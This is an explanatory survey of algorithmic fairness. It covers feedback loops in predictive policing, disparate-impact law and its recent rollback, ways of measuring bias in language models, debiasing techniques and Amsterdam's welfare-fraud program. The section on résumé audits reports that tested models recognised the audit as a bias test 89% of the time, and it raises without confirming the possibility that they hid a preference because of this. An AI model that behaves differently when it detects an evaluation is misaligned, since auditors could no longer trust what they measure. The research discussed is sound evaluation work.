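Minimalism also assumes that predictions don't change the world, but people act on predictions, and their actions can affect the predicted outcome or the records of it. Police departments use such predictions, and Susser's *Predictive Policing and the Ethics of Preemption* describes their growing reliance on information technology, including to decide where to send officers.

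An invented city has two districts, north and south, with 1,000 offences each a year. The city has 100 patrols, and each records 0.5% of the offences in its district, or five a year. Because of an old prejudice, the police start with 60 patrols in the north and 40 in the south, so they record 300 offences in the north and 200 in the south even though the districts have equal crime. The table shows how many patrols the north gets under three ways of using and collecting the records.

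| | Patrols match each district's share of recorded crime | Ten patrols a year move to the district with more recorded crime | Patrols match recorded crime, which includes residents' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Year 2 | 60 | 70 | 56 |
| Year 3 | 60 | 80 | 53 |
| Year 4 | 60 | 90 | 52 |

When each district's share of patrols matches its share of the records, the original mistake stays the same size. The north produces 60% of the records every year, which seems to confirm that it needs 60% of the patrols. When the police move ten patrols a year, the mistake grows quickly, and by the fourth year they record 450 offences in the north and 50 in the south. In the last column, residents of each district also report 200 offences that no patrol saw. These reports don't depend on where the police are, so they gradually correct the mistake.

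A small real difference in crime can also lead to a large difference in policing. Suppose the north has 1,100 offences a year and the south 1,000, and the police start with 50 patrols in each. If they then allocate patrols each year in proportion to recorded crime, the ratio of northern to southern patrols grows by 10% a year. After ten years the north has 72 of the 100 patrols, although it has only 52% of the crime.

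These results depend on the assumption that more patrols record proportionally more crime and prevent none. If patrols deterred offenders, crime would fall where the police concentrated, and the loop would weaken or reverse. The police could also correct the records by dividing the number of recorded offences by the number of patrols, which gives five offences per patrol in both districts of the original example. Engineers can therefore often solve the problem once somebody notices that the records depend on the patrols.

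In this city, the police record more crime in the north, as predicted, but the north does not have more crime. In other cases, a prediction can change the outcome itself. Laufer (2020), in *Compounding Injustice*, found evidence that incarceration raises the chance of later convictions, so a court that jails people because of their high risk scores may cause the convictions that the scores predicted. Similarly, a bank might charge risky borrowers more interest. If 18% of them would default at the ordinary rate and 24% would default at the higher one, a forecast of 24% is accurate, but the bank has caused a quarter of the defaults.

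Darnell's low income is different, because he would have had it whatever the bank predicted. An experiment can help to tell these cases apart. The police could assign some patrols at random, and the bank could offer some risky borrowers the ordinary rate. If 24% of those borrowers still defaulted, the higher rate would not be the cause, and any remaining objection to the forecast would have to be moral. The distinction is less clear over a longer period, because a family that cannot get a mortgage builds up no wealth in a house, and its children may therefore have less saved when they apply for loans.

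### Disparate impact in the law

US law addresses these concerns mainly through disparate impact. The doctrine covers neutral rules that burden one group more, even if nobody intended this, and lets a business keep such a rule if it has a good enough justification. *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2017) discusses a 1969 case in which a court prohibited a company's seniority system that effectively kept Black workers out of better-paid jobs. Hellman thinks the doctrine's structure fits the principle about compounding injustice, because both give a reason against a practice that other reasons can outweigh.

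Eidelson explains that the required justification can be weaker or stronger. Under a weak standard, a business must show only that the rule serves its ordinary goals best. The invented bank would then have to use rent records, which increase its profits and reduce the gap, but it could keep refusing applicants with a 12% risk. Under a strong standard, the benefit to the bank must also be large enough to justify the harm, so the bank might have to accept the $2,000 loss.

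The Constitution does not prohibit disparate impact, according to the Supreme Court, but several statutes do in particular areas, including employment and housing. Federal agencies have recently turned against the doctrine. Executive Order 14281, of April 23, 2025, directed them to eliminate it from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. (NCLC is the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the change.)

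The main change for lenders came from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Since 1977 this regulation had referred to an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. On April 22, 2026, the bureau published a rule, effective July 21, that removes the test and states that the act does not allow disparate-impact claims. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

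Other agencies have moved in the same direction. The Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that it was rescinding part of its civil rights regulations, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). Appel (2026), in *FTC pares back disparate impact*, reported a retreat by the Federal Trade Commission in August. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

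The CFPB argues mainly from the wording of the statute. It says the credit act, unlike some other anti-discrimination laws, contains no language that provides for disparate impact (WBK, *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations*). The change could also reduce banks' compliance and litigation risk, according to the law firm Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* (2026). A moral argument for the change is that anti-discrimination law should only make decisions match individual qualifications, and that reasoning about racial groups fails to respect people as individuals. Eidelson attributes this view to some Supreme Court justices and rejects it.

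NCLC answers that Congress, the courts and regulators have supported disparate impact in lending for 50 years, and that the CFPB itself did so under the three previous administrations. The old regulation also stated that, according to the act's legislative history, Congress had intended an effects test. Eidelson answers on moral grounds that matching decisions to qualifications is not enough when the qualifications themselves differ along racial lines.

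On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued to challenge the rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). NCLC is one of the organizations representing them. Theirs was the second suit against the rule (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). In September, fourteen state attorneys general had issued guidance saying that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable and that they would continue to enforce them (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

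A federal agency cannot repeal a statute, so Darnell might still have a claim under housing or state law if a bank refused him a mortgage. But if the CFPB's reading of the credit act stands, a bank that ignores rent records for other kinds of loans will not violate that act merely because this excludes more people in B. People in B would have to show that the bank treated them differently because of their race.

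## What an unbiased language model would be

A bank can check its model's predictions because it eventually learns who repaid. Language models write text for almost any purpose, and there is often no later outcome to check the text against. If someone asks for a story about a nurse and the model makes the nurse a woman, nothing that happens later can show that the nurse should have been a man, so no one can calculate a false positive rate for the story or test its calibration.

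Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Bias to Positionality* that when a program makes decisions about people, a law or a benchmark can supply the standard from which a bias departs, but that nothing supplies one in the general use of a language model. This is too sweeping, because many requests come with a standard. A translation should match the original, and two identical job applications should get the same rating. But a request for a story, a joke or advice about a quarrel usually has many equally good answers.

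### Harm to people's chances and harm to their image

Researchers distinguish two ways a model can harm a group. Allocative harm occurs when the group gets less of something, such as jobs, loans or medical care. Representational harm occurs when a model portrays the group in a demeaning or stereotyped way, or leaves it out.

Allocative harm usually has identifiable victims, such as the applicants whom a program wrongly rejects, whereas representational harm tends to build up over many texts. One story about a female nurse harms nobody, but a boy who reads a hundred of them and never meets a male nurse may conclude that the job is not for him. Counting characters misses part of the problem, because a model could write about equal numbers of men and women and still portray them in stereotyped ways. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) recounts a study by Lucy and Bamman, which found that stories by GPT-3,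 an early language model, described feminine characters mainly by their appearance and associated masculine ones with power.

Later researchers often repeat a complaint that originated in the 2020 survey by Blodgett and colleagues. As *Justice After Identity* summarizes it, many studies of bias in language technology find a difference between groups without specifying what harm it does, which social structures are involved, or why anyone should change it. Suppose a study finds that 90% of a model's fictional nurses are women. The worry might be that the stories discourage boys from becoming nurses, that they misinform readers about the profession, or that they treat caring as women's work. Matching the real share of women could keep the stories from misinforming readers, but it would do little to keep them from discouraging boys.

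### One nurse, four baselines

*AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind with GPT-3.5, a model from 2023. The model wrote 40 stories about each occupation from prompts that did not mention gender. The nurse was a woman in 36 of 40 stories, and the civil engineer was a man in 31 of 40.

Whether the nurse stories are biased depends on the baseline. According to US labour statistics for 2025, which *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reproduces, women make up 87.3% of registered nurses.

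| Baseline | Share of nurses who should be women | Verdict on 36 women in 40 stories |
|---|---|---|
| Present US statistics | 87.3%, or about 35 in 40 | No sign of bias, since chance easily explains one extra woman |
| Equal shares | 50%, or 20 in 40 | Strong bias towards women |
| The user's context | Depends on the place, period and purpose of the story | Unknown without the context |
| An ideal | Depends on the ideal | Biased if the aim is to loosen the link between women and nursing |

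Matching the statistics keeps the fictional world close to the real one. But the statistics vary by country and year, so someone has to choose which to use, as with the reference classes discussed earlier. A story also isn't a forecast, so a writer who invents a male nurse has made no mistake. A model that tried to be accurate one story at a time would make every US nurse a woman, because that is always the likelier sex, and its stories would then match the statistics less well because they would include no male nurses.

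Equal shares avoid this and are easy to check, but a reader who learned about nursing from such stories would greatly overestimate how many nurses are men. The rule also gives absurd results when a group's absence is part of the subject. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) opens with a well-known case in which Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis.

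For the prompt "Write a love story about a nurse", *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) prefers a balance of genders and orientations, or at least a match with real-world shares, to always using one default. This is a reasonable minimum, since either baseline would give readers some variety, but the two baselines are 37 percentage points apart.

A model could instead follow the user's context. A story set in a military hospital in 1916 and one for a recruitment leaflet call for different portrayals of nurses. Problems arise when the model has to guess the context. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, six of the ten civil engineers in stories generated in Germany were women, compared with none of the ten in India. Ten stories per country are too few to estimate either share well, but they show what adapting to a place might look like. A model that adapted to India in this way would serve an Indian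 woman badly if she wanted to read about an engineer like herself.

The remaining option is to follow an ideal. A publisher of careers books might want most of its fictional nurses to be men, to make the job seem open to boys. Someone else might want stories that honour the women who built the profession. Both aims are respectable, but they require different stories.

Models do not consistently follow any of these baselines. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) examined stories about 106 occupations by several language models. Women were more than 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men were more than 80% in only five. One suggested explanation is that developers overcorrected when they trained models to avoid bias, but this cannot fully explain the results for a base model studied in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026). Before any such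 training, that model already gave women a larger share than US statistics show in nearly all of 84 occupations.

The symmetry theory of bias does not settle which baseline to use either. Waters and Honenberger define bias by the symmetry that is relevant in a context, and people who disagree about the nurse disagree about which symmetry is relevant. Wang and colleagues recommend letting the user choose where possible. The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" can mean "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor", and a translation program can show both. A program that writes stories could similarly ask for the nurse's sex or offer two openings. This works for one trait, but few users would answer questions about every character's sex, age, religion and class before reading a story.

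### Two names on the same résumé

In hiring, the standard is clear. If two applications differ only in the applicant's name, a difference in the model's decisions is hard to defend. Researchers can therefore test language models the same way they have long tested employers.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of fictitious applicants for real US job postings. Each pair had one applicant with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name. For each applicant, the model answered "yes" or "no" to whether the employer should call them. GPT-3.5, released in 2023, answered "yes" for only the white applicant in 953 pairs and for only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Every model from 2024 or later either showed no clear gap or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points. The results for sex were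 similar, with the 2023 model favouring men and most later models favouring women. The study includes only one model from 2023, so it is weak evidence about that generation, but it shows that language models do not inevitably favour white applicants or men.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applicants one at a time, made yes/no decisions, or ranked four applicants together. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. For hiring, a follow-up with more data ruled out a ranking penalty as large as one reported in an earlier study of charitable aid. The lending and triage rankings were not precise enough to rule out a penalty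 of that size.

The order of the list seemed to matter at least as much as race, and being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places on average. Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the models always ranked four applications equal when they differed only in names suggesting different races. Asked what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. But they also ranked applicants equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties do not prove that the models were hiding a preference. To learn how a model ranks people, an auditor has to disguise the test by mixing applications of different quality.

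A model can also look fair or unfair depending on which of its answers the auditor examines. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave each of 2,484 anonymous résumés twelve identities, combining two genders with six racial or ethnic groups. Five older models estimated a salary for each version and, on average, gave the male versions between 0.98% and 2.82% more. However, Keita and colleagues had varied the descriptions as well as the names and pronouns, using words such as "decisive" for the men and "empathetic" for the women. In a smaller test with the same descriptions for both, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as ordinary recruiters, but in only one of four acting as senior experts.

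A salary estimate is also more ambiguous than a decision to call someone. If employers pay women less, a lower estimate may correctly predict what a woman will earn, but an employer who used it to decide what to offer her would perpetuate that inequality. The instruction "Estimate a salary" does not specify whether the model should describe the labour market or recommend fair pay, and equal treatment is clearly the right standard only for the recommendation.

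### Models that pass the test and keep the association

Modern models rarely agree with an openly prejudiced statement. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024; preprint of a 2025 article) confirmed this for GPT-4. When a question gave too little information to tell, for example, which of two people had done something wrong, the model correctly said so 98% of the time.

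They then adapted a psychological test of associations. The model receives a shuffled list of words, such as "office" and "wedding", and must write one of two names, such as Ben or Julia, after each. The score is the share of career words given to Ben plus the share of family words given to Julia, minus 1. If Ben gets six of seven career words and Julia gets five of seven family words, the score is 6/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.57. The score is 1 when every word follows the stereotype and 0 when the names are split evenly within each category.

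Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes and found significant bias for 19 of them. In one example, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black". The models also made biased choices in related decisions, such as who should lead a management workshop and who should lead one on weddings, though this effect was weaker.

The word test may not measure prejudice. The model has to attach one of two names to every word, and an association is its only basis for choosing between them. Wang and colleagues point out that a model must have learned an association to recognize a stereotype. Whether the test measures prejudice is a question of construct validity, and the workshop decisions help to answer it because they show the associations affecting more than word lists.

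In February 2026, Apsel and Jones repeated the word test on 15 stereotypes, with and without the intermediate reasoning that many models now write before they answer (*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*).

| Model family | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
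| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Neutral words such as "cause", which often appears near unpleasant words, kept their associations in all four model families, so reasoning did not weaken associations in general. Apsel and Jones suggest that, in some models, reasoning brings in the values that developers taught the model about social groups. The GPT figures compare two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so part of that drop may not come from reasoning. The Claude comparison avoids this problem because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. They acknowledge that a model with a low score might be less biased or only better at this test.

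### When treating groups alike is the mistake

Most tests of bias reward a model for giving the same answer whichever group a question mentions. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 earlier benchmarks and found that a model could do well on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. But group differences sometimes matter. For example, US law has applied the military draft only to men, and a synagogue may consider religion when it hires someone to direct its policies.

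Wang and colleagues call the ability to recognize such cases *difference awareness*. They wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which call for treating two groups differently and half for treating them alike. Their main measure is the share of the first half on which the model picks the right group. A model that always distinguished between groups could get a perfect score on this measure, so they added a second, in which they divide the number of correct distinctions by the sum of that number and the number of distinctions the model made where it should have made none. On a benchmark with 1,000 questions of each kind, a model that always distinguished, and picked the right group whenever there was one, would score 1,000 / (1,000 + 1,000) = 0.5 on the second measure.

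They tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 on earlier fairness benchmarks but rarely reached 0.75 on the new measures. Telling a model to be unbiased usually lowered its difference awareness. For example, a model might correctly answer that women are overrepresented in an occupation, but deny it when told to be fair.

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) used the half of this test that concerns values rather than facts. The table gives the difference awareness of GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest OpenAI model named in the paper.

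| Subject of the questions | Question asked once | Asked again with an instruction to be unbiased | Asked again with no new instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Offensive phrases | 27% | 9% | 8% |
| Affirmative action | 77% | 5% | 6% |
| Cultural appropriation | 40% | 2% | 5% |

The scores collapsed after the instruction, consistent with the earlier finding, but they fell almost as far when the researchers merely repeated the question. The wording about bias therefore explains little of the fall in this model. The model may have treated the repetition as a sign that its first answer was wrong.

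Zhang and colleagues propose making the model decide whether group membership matters before it answers. This raised GPT-5.6 Luna's difference awareness on all four subjects, to 90% on affirmative action. On that subject, however, the model decided that group membership mattered in 97% of cases, when it did in only half, and its accuracy over all the questions fell from 60% to 52%. The method had mostly shifted the model from treating groups alike by default to distinguishing between them by default.

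The answer key is also open to dispute. One question asks whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black Americans, white Americans or neither as management analysts. Wang and colleagues count "Black Americans" as correct because they are underrepresented in the job, but many people oppose affirmative action and would choose "neither". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that users with different values may prefer other tests. But a politically neutral model would presumably explain that people disagree, and the three options don't allow this.

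### What counts as politically neutral

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a definition of political bias in late 2025. In October, OpenAI described a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, some worded neutrally and others with a liberal or conservative slant. A language model graded the answers for five faults: expressing a political opinion as its own, covering one side of an issue more than another, dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, and refusing to engage without a good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers, including those on non-political subjects such as recipes and computer code, showed signs of political bias.

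Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, compared answers to 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides. A pair might ask for one essay in favour of stricter gun laws and one against. A grading model checked whether the two answers were equally helpful, and separately whether they acknowledged opposing views and whether the tested model refused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94% of pairs, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 89% for GPT-5. A model that gave equally one-sided answers to both requests could score well on even-handedness, although OpenAI's grader might mark down each answer.

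US Executive Order 14319, of July 23, 2025, requires language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The order names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example of an ideological dogma that the models must not favour. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts, and gave them until March 11, 2026 to update their procedures.

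The companies measure what a model writes, but this part of the order concerns what its developers intended. If a model picked up a political slant from its training text, it could fail both companies' tests without its developer having broken the federal rule on intentional judgments. A developer who trained a model to give the answers Wang and colleagues prefer about affirmative action might break that rule, even if the purpose was to make the model fairer.

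All three standards contain value judgments. Someone has to decide which questions have two respectable sides. Few people want a model to be even-handed about slavery, and a model that treated a well-established fact as one opinion among several would mislead its users. *Justice After Identity* notes that a model may look politically biased simply because it rejects a falsehood. It also warns that a consistent emphasis on rights, tolerance and inclusion may reflect a particular moral outlook, even if that outlook is defensible. The order's choice of example is also a political judgment, since supporters of diversity programs see them as a remedy for discrimination, not a dogma.

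The best defence of neutrality accepts this and treats neutrality as a duty that comes with a role. A judge or a reference librarian has political opinions, but serves people who disagree and should not use the position to win them over. A company whose model talks to millions of people has a similar reason for restraint, because even a slight slant could influence many of them in the same direction. People on opposite sides can support this rule, since neither wants the other to control the model. They can check whether the model follows it by swapping the sides in a request and comparing the answers.

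Swapping the sides in a request and comparing the responses works well when the request is for help, such as editing a speech or summarizing a party's case. It works less well for questions of fact, because the evidence may favour one side. A model that supported a true claim and a false one with equal confidence would pass this test but be a poor source of information. Neutrality is therefore a workable standard for disputes about values, provided that factual claims are judged separately for accuracy. People will still disagree about which questions concern values and which concern facts.

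A model that is neutral in one setting is not guaranteed to be neutral in another. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which the framing of the conversation accounted for about 90% of the variation in models' answers to a political questionnaire. A model's left-right score on a questionnaire may therefore be a poor guide to how it will answer a particular user.

### Two proposals to stop asking whether a model is biased

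*Justice After Identity* proposes replacing the single scale of bias with a map of a model's moral commitments. A researcher would ask whose welfare the model gives weight to, which inequalities it objects to, and whether it protects liberty even when doing so makes people worse off overall.

In one proposed test, a researcher describes an invented society of Orins, Belans and Taves, with different incomes, health and opportunities, and asks the model how to share resources. The researcher then gives the groups familiar names and asks again. If the model's decision changes although everyone's circumstances are the same, it was responding to the names. In another test, the researcher makes a historically dominant group the poorest, to see whether the model helps whoever is worst off or whichever group it usually treats as disadvantaged.

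These tests would show more than a bias score does. Two models might both recommend giving more to a poor minority, one because its members are poor and the other because they are a minority, and the tests could distinguish them. But the paper reports no results from such tests, so it is unclear how stable a model's commitments would be. Describing a model's commitments also does not show which ones it should have. An applicant whom a hiring model rejected because of her name needs to show that the model treated her wrongly, and a description of its moral outlook is only a step towards that.

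*Justice After Identity* also suggests that a language model might approach a "view from everywhere", because it has learned from people in many social positions and occupies none itself. Murray-Rust and colleagues reply that its text comes from a particular collection, which particular people filtered and a particular company shaped. In their view, the model still has a particular standpoint, but the origins of that standpoint are no longer apparent.

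They propose asking what position a model's output reflects. They take this idea of *positionality* from feminist theories of knowledge, in which researchers state how their own background and commitments affect what they see. A language model's position builds up in layers: the training text, the later training, the company's standing instructions, the application and the conversation. At each layer, they distinguish the position of the people who made it, the behaviour those people intended and what the model does. In one example, the makers of a large collection of web text tried to filter out harmful material, but the filter also removed text in African-American English and text about LGBTQ people.

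For the nurse story, this approach has the advantage that nobody has to pretend that one share of women is the unbiased one. A critic can ask which texts made a female nurse the default, whether the company tried to change that default, and whether the user could. The critic can also use the approach to describe faults that are hard to express as bias, such as a writing assistant that steers every story towards the same kind of ending.

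It is less useful to someone who has to decide whether a model is acceptable. If a company disclosed that its model portrays nurses as women and engineers as men, the disclosure would not justify the portrayal. Murray-Rust and colleagues want a stated position to be open to challenge, but a challenger needs a reason, usually that the model misinforms, demeans or disadvantages someone. They also accept that bias is an effective way to describe problems in decisions about people, where an outside standard exists. A company that sells one model for both fiction and hiring would therefore need both vocabularies, and for hiring it would still have to determine whether the model is biased.

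## How far technical repair goes, and who settles the rest

A company that finds its hiring model biased can try *debiasing*, which means changing the data, training or outputs to reduce a chosen measure of bias. In *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected 341 publications on the subject, and free software packages offer many of the methods. Developers first choose a measure, such as equal selection rates, and then decide whether to change the data, the training or the outputs. According to *AI Fairness 360* (2018), which describes one of these packages, the second choice depends on what they control. For example, developers who have only a finished model can adjust only its outputs.

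The two invented groups of 100 students from the start of this reference can illustrate one method of each type. In group A, 50 students will leave without finishing, and in group B, 20 will. The program flags 50 students in A and 20 in B.

*Reweighing* changes the data by giving each past student a weight. The weight is the number of students one would expect with that student's group and outcome if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual number. Since 70 of the 200 students leave, one would expect 35 to leave in each group.

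| | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, left | 50 | 35 | 0.70 |
| Group A, finished | 50 | 65 | 1.30 |
| Group B, left | 20 | 35 | 1.75 |
| Group B, finished | 80 | 65 | 0.81 |

With these weights, both groups appear to have a base rate of 35%. *Debiasing classifiers* (2020) reports that the method was introduced to enforce statistical parity, so using it assumes that the model should not learn the difference between the groups. That assumption is reasonable if the college was too quick to record students in A as failures. But if students in A really leave more often, perhaps because they run out of money, the new model will underestimate their risk and some of their help will go elsewhere.

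*Adversarial debiasing* changes the training. Developers train a second model, the adversary, to predict each person's group from the first model's predictions, and they penalize the first model when the adversary does well. An adversary that labels every flagged student "A" and the rest "B" would be correct for 130 of the 200. If the program flagged the same share of each group, the adversary could do no better than chance. Developers choose the size of the penalty, which determines how much accuracy they give up, and what information the adversary receives. Giving it only the predictions favours equal flag rates, while also telling it who left favours equal error rates.

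Equalized-odds post-processing, from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), changes the outputs. The program's false negative rate is 20% in both groups, but its false positive rate is 20% in A and 5% in B. A university that has only the flags can equalize the rates by randomly removing each flag in B with a probability of 4% and flagging each unflagged student there with a probability of 16%. On average, 16 of the 20 students in B who will leave then have a flag, as before, but so do 16 of the 80 who will finish. The program's mistakes rise from 28 to 40, and nobody in A is better off. Using the method is justified only if equal error rates are worth the extra mistakes and the university may treat students differently because of their group.

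Critics call it "levelling down" when a program becomes fairer by serving some people worse and nobody better. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) note that earlier studies found this in programs that process images and text. They tested eight debiasing methods on 44 tasks using tables of data, such as predicting income or credit risk, and found instead that one group's gain went with another's loss. Depending on the method, the share of disadvantaged people who got the favourable result rose strongly in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, and the share of advantaged people who got it fell strongly in 31.3% to 62.5%.

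Chen and colleagues also tried applying the best method only to the disadvantaged groups. This helped those groups without making the others worse off, and it raised the overall selection rate by only about one percentage point. A lender could do this by making a few more loans, but a college with a fixed number of places could not.

### The case for repair

Many repairs sacrifice less accuracy than the lottery. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that an ordinary, well-tuned image model could match or beat models built with special fairness methods. Randomly altering the training images, a routine technique, made models fairer and more accurate on several datasets.

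Simply retraining a model can help too, because equally accurate models may treat groups differently. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) trained about four million models on public data about lending, employment and mortgages. The difference between the groups' selection rates often varied by about 20% from the best model to the worst, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. They estimate that renting the computers to train all four million would cost about $165. Lenders use much larger datasets, on which retrained models would probably differ less, so Hays and colleagues call their results illustrative.

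Hays and colleagues propose a rule for when a company should stop searching for a fairer model, in answer to sceptics who object that the search could go on forever. If training another model costs *c* and the company values each point of reduction in the gap at *b*, it should stop when the next model's expected improvement is no more than *c*/*b*. For example, if a model costs $10 and a point is worth $5,000, the company stops when it expects the next model to narrow the gap by 0.002 points or less. In their tests, the expected gain fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models. The method gives a court good evidence that more retraining would achieve little, but somebody still has to decide how much each point of reduction is worth.

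Algorithms can also make discrimination easier to prove. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a woman who sues a real-estate company that hires fewer women than men. The company replies that it values work experience, and that the men had more. She suspects it came up with this reason afterwards, but nobody can rerun the managers' decisions to find out. If the company had used an algorithm, her lawyers could change the sex on an application and compare the scores. They could also look up the target variable. If it was first-year sales, they might find that predicting sales over two years instead would remove the gap and cost the company almost nothing, which would make its choice hard to defend.

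The lawyers can do this only if the company has kept its data and programs and has to hand them over. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without rules requiring both, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

Better prediction can also help disadvantaged groups directly. Kleinberg and colleagues cite a study of bail in New York, which found that an algorithm could in principle let the city jail 42% fewer people with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic people, who make up nine-tenths of the jail population, would benefit most. In a recruitment field experiment by Avery and others, evaluators rated women lower than men, but the gap closed when they saw the applicants' AI scores. The employer would have hired fewer women with the AI tool than without it only if the tool had been substantially biased against them.

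All these results compare algorithms with the people who would otherwise decide, and by that standard the technical thesis is well supported. An audit can also measure the effect of choosing one target variable over another, but the law or the company has to determine which effects are acceptable.

### Biased programmers or biased data?

In 2019 and 2020, a field experiment tested what makes developers produce biased programs. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, gave about 400 machine-learning engineers the same job, which was to predict people's scores on a mathematics test from facts in a job application. Most of the engineers were taking a university course, and 60 were freelancers. They worked under four conditions, assigned at random:

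- The first group received training data with a realistic flaw, in that some kinds of people were missing from the sample.
- The second received data without this flaw.
- The third received the flawed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The fourth received the flawed data, the reminder and a plain guide to correcting for missing people.

The engineers' programs then made 8.2 million predictions about 20,000 new people whose real scores were known. Cowgill and colleagues also changed only the sex listed on some applications to see whether the predictions changed.

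Flawed data caused most of the bias. About a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers' behaviour, because those with good data worked longer and responded more to rewards. The reminder made programs more accurate, mainly by reducing variance rather than bias. Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder.

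Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or engineers with low scores on a test of unconscious bias wrote less biased programs. However, programs written by men tended to make similar errors, so averaging the predictions of a man's program and a woman's gave better results than averaging those of two men's programs.

The experiment supports LeCun's position in the argument about training data, but only for a task with an agreed answer. Everyone's real test score was available, so "bias" meant a wrong estimate, and the engineers did not have to decide what counts as success or whose errors matter more. Engineers' tools have also changed a great deal since 2020, and newer trials of this kind are hard to find.

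There is even less evidence on whether philosophical training leads developers to build fairer systems, and no trial seems to have tested it. Studies of fairness software usually examine how people use it or why they want it. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), eleven practitioners tried two packages for the first time and described their thoughts aloud. *From Expectation to Habit* (2024) found that practitioners intend to adopt such software mainly if they expect it to reduce bias, but this doesn't show that using it makes their programs fairer.

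Ethical arguments can change what managers do, though not always for the better. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) randomly assigned business decision-makers to read different arguments. Those who read that algorithmic bias is inescapable tended to abandon AI for human review, even when the AI reduced racial and gender disparities and engineers could have improved it further. Arguments that compared the AI with existing practice had the opposite effect.

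### Amsterdam's welfare program

Amsterdam tried to build a fair program for finding faulty welfare applications, and followed nearly all expert advice. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts what happened, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical analysis.

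The city had reason to be careful, because the national government, with the help of an earlier algorithm, had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the affair in 2021.

In Amsterdam, a caseworker checks each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a program to take over the caseworker's check. The city wanted to investigate fewer people but find errors in a larger share of investigations, and expected to save €2.4 million a year.

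The developers chose a type of model that people can inspect. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and any previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and likely proxies such as postal codes. The city tested the program for bias, assessed its effect on human rights and listed it in a public register. It also consulted a data protection officer, a data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, all of whom approved.

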